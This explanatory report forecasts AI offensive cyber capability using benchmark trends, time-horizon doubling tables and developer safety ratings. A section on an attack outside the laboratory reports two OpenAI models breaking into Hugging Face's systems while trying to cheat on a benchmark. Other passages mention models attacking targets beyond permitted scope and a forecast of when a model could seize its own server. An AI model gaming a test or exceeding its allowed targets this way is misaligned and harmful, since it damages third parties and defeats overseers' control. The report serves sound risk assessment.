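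Larger token budgets explain little of the growth in time horizons. AISI and Lyptus each held the token limit fixed across models, so their trends reflect better models and perhaps better agent software. Budgets matter more when evaluators raise the limit between models. Comparing a 2024 score at a tight limit with a 2026 score at 100 million tokens could overstate the improvement, because the older model might also have scored higher with more tokens.

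## What this implies for forecasts of offensive cyber capability

Forecasters can predict offensive capability from a general measure, such as a capabilities index or the time horizon on software tasks, if they assume that security ability improves with it. They can also extend the trend in security results directly, which requires no such assumption but draws on fewer models and tests. People made both kinds of forecast in 2025, and most of those that can now be checked were too low.

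### A forecast from a general rating

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted models' scores on Cybench from a general rating, their Elo on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. Almost every leading model had an Elo rating, whereas most developers no longer disclosed how much computation they used in training.

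The method has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the ratings of the leading models by release date, counting a model as leading if no earlier model had a higher rating. The second fits an S-curve that converts ratings into benchmark scores. If x is the release date, z the rating and y the score, then

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

where c, d, e and f are numbers estimated from the data. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

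$$y = \sigma\big(ecx + ed + f\big)$$

The result is an S-curve in the release date, the same shape a forecaster would get by fitting scores to dates directly. Going through ratings helps because it uses more data. Many models have a rating but no Cybench score, and they can still be used to fit the straight line. Weaker models with a Cybench score can be used to fit the S-curve, even if they were never among the leaders.

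The second step also assumes something about transfer that is roughly the by-product view. It treats any two models with the same rating as equally good at Cybench, whenever they came out and whatever their developers trained them on. If developers add security training, new models will score above the old curve and the forecast will be too low.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on past data from 38 models and six general benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted the method to the first group and predicted the scores of leading models in the second. They then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores from release dates alone. Replacing the Elo rating with the main statistical component of the other benchmark scores reduced the error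 to 8.2 points, but fewer models had the necessary scores.

This test is limited evidence that a security forecast would be reliable. The six benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, and included no security tasks or agents. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, while the Cybench forecast extended 11 months ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted a January 2026 Cybench score of 55% with simple agent software and 66% with the best publicly available software. Their best guess for when a model would reach 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

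According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 89% of Cybench tasks on an average attempt, and Opus 4.6 solved 100% in February 2026. The Opus 4.5 score was 23 points above the January forecast, more than twice the typical error in the backtest, and came about a year earlier than the forecast implied.

Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons. Even if Opus 4.5 had failed the other five, it would have scored about 78%, still well above the forecast. The result for Opus 4.6 is less certain, because five failures would lower its score to 87.5%. AI World also describes the Opus 4.6 result as about 100% with 30 attempts per task, which would be much weaker than 100% on an average attempt. Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks on every attempt in April 2026, at the very start of the 95% interval.

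Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative, because they fitted it mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length. Reasoning models can make better use of a large inference budget. But the forecast's error could also have come from security training, and it is impossible to tell which from the Cybench score alone. To find out, a forecaster could put the actual rating of Opus 4.5 into the old S-curve. A result of about 89% would mean that general ability had grown faster than expected, while about 66% would mean that the relationship between general ability and security had changed. The comparison would need ratings on the original scale, since Elo scores depend on which other models are in the pool.

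### Extending the security trend

The second approach starts from a measured security horizon. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

The table starts from a horizon of 3.2 hours, Lyptus's result for Claude Opus 4.6, and applies the doubling times from the earlier comparison of software and offensive tasks. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to reach 40 hours, a working week.

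| Rate | Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, offensive tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 7.5 hours | 36 months |
| Lyptus, offensive tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 14 hours | 21 months |
| AISI, offensive tasks since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 19 hours | 17 months |
| AISI's fit to METR's software results since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 23 hours | 15 months |
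| METR, software tasks since 2024 | 89 days | 55 hours | 11 months |

A forecaster who applies METR's rate for software gets a horizon of 55 hours after a year, about four times the 14 hours given by Lyptus's recent rate for security. An expert would need less than two working days for a 14-hour task and more than a working week for a 55-hour one. These figures illustrate how much the choice of rate matters and are not predictions.

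The error from using a general coding rate to forecast offensive cyber capability depends heavily on which rate is used. Replacing AISI's security estimate with its closely matched software estimate raises the forecast only from 19 to 23 hours.

The forecast depends as much on the starting point as on the growth rate. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon was 10.5 hours with a larger token budget, instead of 3.1. At Lyptus's recent growth rate, a 10.5-hour horizon would reach 45 hours after a year, almost as long as a 3.2-hour horizon would reach at the rate borrowed from software. A forecast that does not state the token budget is therefore hard to interpret.

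Existing tests also can't show which row was right. The longest task in AISI's collection takes an expert 12 hours, so a model with a 14-hour horizon and one with a 55-hour horizon would both succeed at nearly every task in it. AISI says it can't calculate horizons for the best models if it removes its token limit.

### Choosing a measure

If the by-product view is right, the general coding trend is a better guide than security scores, which are a noisier measurement of the same underlying ability. If security appears to lag, a forecaster should suspect that the tests are at fault and expect the gap to close. If security is a separate skill, its trend depends on how much developers invest in security training. It could speed up or stall when a company changes its plans, so knowing those plans would help a forecaster more than another year of general benchmark scores. If ability carries over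 unevenly, finding flaws, building exploits and attacking whole networks each need a separate forecast rather than a single number for security.

The Claude results suggest that forecasts need different measures for finding flaws and for developing exploits. Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, although Anthropic had intentionally left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, so an index of general ability is probably a fair guide to discovery. Opus 5 was much weaker at developing complete exploits. A forecast of exploit development based only on general ability may therefore be too low for a developer that trains for security, or for a larger model whose extra ability barely shows on coding tests.

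Each measure can also lead forecasters to different mistakes. Security tests eventually saturate, as Cybench did, and scores that level off near the maximum are easy to mistake for a slowdown in progress.

After a sudden jump, one model is not enough to tell whether growth has also sped up. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every 4.7 months and a model arrives seven months ahead of that trend. Its horizon is then about 2.8 times what the trend predicted. If the jump was a single event and growth continues at the old rate, later models will stay at about 2.8 times the old trend. If the doubling time has also halved, they will reach about 16 times the old trend after a year. The success of the Astra models in late 2026 makes it less plausible that the spring jump was a single event, though their test results cannot be placed on the earlier trend.

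Complete attacks create false jumps, because one missing step can block everything after it. Imagine an attack with 32 steps in which a model succeeds at 31 of them 99% of the time but at the last one only 2% of the time. It completes the attack in 1.5% of attempts:

$$0.99^{31} \times 0.02 \approx 0.015$$

If the model learns to do the last step half the time, the completion rate rises to 37%, but the average number of steps completed rises by only about a third of a step. The same improvement would look like a breakthrough to a forecaster who followed only completed attacks, and like almost no change to one who followed only the average.

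Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* makes a similar argument about the network The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, but Opus 4.6 had already come very close, so finishing did not by itself imply a large gain in ability. That argument applies only to this network, and Mythos Preview was well ahead on other tests such as ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress. It is safest to track both the completion rate and the step at which failed attempts stop.

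### Other forecasts and what happened

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes very rapid AI progress through the end of 2027. In its security supplement, *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted that the best model inside a leading US company would score 80% on Cybench by December 2025 and 100% by December 2026. This was closer than the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, but still too low. Dean's rules also gave the model ten submissions per task and feedback on whether each was right, so 80% is less impressive than Opus 4.5's 89% on an average attempt. But they limited the cost to what a human would charge, which makes 80% harder to reach.

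Dean also forecast a "hacking horizon", the time a team of five top professionals would need for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts, at no greater cost than the team. The table shows his figures and the doubling time each interval implies.

| Period | Hacking horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 10 to 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2025 to December 2026 | 50 minutes to 5 hours | 4.6 months |
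| December 2026 to April 2027 | 5 to 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| April to August 2027 | 24 to 400 hours | 1 month |
| August to December 2027 | 400 to 200,000 hours | 2 weeks |

The first two rates are close to the 4.7 months that AISI later measured. The horizons are not comparable with those of Lyptus or AISI, which use one expert's time and set no limit based on human wages. Dean's 50 minutes for five people is about four hours of human work, not far from Lyptus's 3.2 hours, but the definitions differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

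The forecast accelerates in 2027 because Dean changed his method. He based the first part on Cybench, a direct measure of hacking ability, using the times of the fastest human teams and assuming that real hacking tasks are harder than competition puzzles. Once scores reached 100%, Cybench could no longer measure improvement. He then tied the horizon to a general measure, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, which he expected to rise from 2 in December 2026 to 1,000 a year later.

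In a poll of ten people at a security forecasting session, the average answer was that a model would need a horizon of roughly 3,000 hours to take control of its own server in a very secure data centre. On Dean's path, the leading company's model reaches that horizon in about October 2027. If the horizon instead kept doubling every 4.7 months from 5 hours in December 2026, it would reach 3,000 hours in mid-2030, more than two and a half years later. Events up to December 2026 can't settle which path is right, because the two diverge only after that date.

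AISI's own forecasts were more clearly wrong. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, adds that progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them during the year. The configuration error makes the failed prediction less clear-cut, because AISI had made it for a network where the models would first have to break into the outer systems.

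Companies' own safety ratings also rose quickly. OpenAI rates its models' cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. Broadly, a model is High if it removes obstacles that keep attackers from working on a larger scale, and Critical if it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal alone, without human help. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), as a precaution, treated that model as High, making it the first to get this rating at launch. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating at its launch in November, and AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's judgement of both models, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

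The move from High to Critical took a little under seven months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, horizons would have grown about 2.7-fold in that time, so crossing both thresholds in one year does not require a sudden acceleration. The dates are poor data for a trend because OpenAI assigned the High rating before it was sure that the model deserved it, the definitions leave room for judgement, and the distance between the two levels has no unit. They still matter for planning, since an organisation that expected several years between the two levels would have had about seven months.

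### An attack outside the laboratory

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that nobody could have predicted the details of the hack, but that the models' ability to carry it out should not have been a surprise. Several tests had already pointed to this ability. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over one of AISI's simulated company networks. In Irregular's tests on the FrontierCyber benchmark, it found new vulnerabilities in widely used software and in mobile devices. Epoch AI's index of security ability put both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier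 trend. The right warnings are easier to pick out after an attack, but these results agreed even though they came from different organisations using different methods.

The incident is also a reason not to treat a failed test as proof of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it took part in a successful attack on a real company. The other model may have done the hardest work, and Hugging Face's systems were a different kind of target. The number of agents may also have helped. In an investigation published in August 2026, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Most evaluations score one agent at a time, so they would miss abilities that only a group has.

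### Capability and real-world risk

Many security professionals object that forecasts of test scores do not predict harm, and the Zero Energy network illustrates why. According to Help Net Security, the network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. It had no real users and none of the old equipment that real companies accumulate. A model succeeded by recovering a single administrator credential, and did not have to steal or damage anything afterwards. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would also face the developer's safeguards, the initial break-in and a security team.

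Harm also depends on who has access and what they want. A rough way to write this is

$$\text{successful attacks} = N \times p$$

where N is the number of attempts and p is the chance that each succeeds. Capability tests say something about p, and only for targets like the one in the test. They say nothing about N. If a developer restricts a model to a few hundred trusted defenders, p may be high while N stays close to zero. In July 2026, Epoch AI thought that the most capable models had so far been mainly good for security, probably because of such restrictions, and pointed to a large rise in the number of serious vulnerabilities that companies had disclosed and repaired.

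The scores are still useful, although the objection is correct about what they measure, because N can rise much faster than p. If a capable model becomes freely available and attempts go from 100 to 10,000, a 1% success rate means 100 successful attacks instead of one, with no improvement in the model. By then it is too late to start preparing, so a forecast of p is useful even while access is restricted. The Hugging Face attack also shows that an attempt does not require a person with bad intentions.

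Simplified tests do not always exaggerate the danger. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test had no defenders, which made it easier than attacking a well-run company, but many organisations have no one watching their network at night.

Real attacks are the most direct evidence, though public information about them is limited. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget says that an AI-powered attack took down some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. These reports show that attackers have access to useful models and are willing to use them, but not how much the AI contributed, since "AI-assisted" could describe anything from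 help writing an email to an attack that a model ran by itself.

Capability forecasts are better for deciding when to prepare than for predicting how many attacks will happen. The NCSC has advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. If models' time horizons double every 4.7 months, a year-old assessment describes models with about a sixth of the current horizon.

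### What to track in the next generations

By December 2026, success rates on the best-known tests had become nearly useless for tracking the strongest models, but the time and cost of each success were still informative. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's and cost 61% less. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Cost also affects N, because it limits how many attempts an attacker can afford.

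Tests that the best models still fail are also worth following, especially those that give partial credit. Anthropic reports results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox in its system card for Mythos 5.1. A forecaster should plot these results separately from those on vulnerability discovery and attacks on whole networks, and record the token limit and exact model version.

AISI plans a version of Zero Energy with separate starting points outside and inside the network. The results from the outside start will show how much the configuration error helped the Astra models. AISI also intends to test other companies' models, which would show whether OpenAI's success comes from something particular to its training or whether several developers have reached the same level. Adding an active security team would be even more informative. AISI took five months to design, build and secure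 Zero Energy, slightly longer than one doubling time at its last published rate, so new tests have to be well beyond current models' abilities when work on them begins.

A forecaster can check whether general measures are still a good guide by comparing each new model's security score with the score its general ability predicts. A score far above the prediction suggests security training or some other change that the general index misses, and developers' statements about training then become important. If the next model that, like Opus 5, has had no cyber training comes close to the best security models, general progress will be the better basis for a forecast. If it falls further behind, the security trend should get more weight.

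How long developers can restrict access depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a delay of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter delay applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. Epoch AI doubts the calculation is this simple, because Mythos Preview was so far above the trend that open models may need longer to reach it. Comparing each new open model with Mythos Preview's April results would show whether the delay is still shrinking.

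Forecasters also need to watch what models do without being asked. After the incidents in cyber evaluations, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from very low to low. Evaluators could report how often a model attacked something outside the permitted target in every security test. Two models with the same score may differ greatly in how often they do this, and a forecaster who considered only capability would rate them as equally dangerous.
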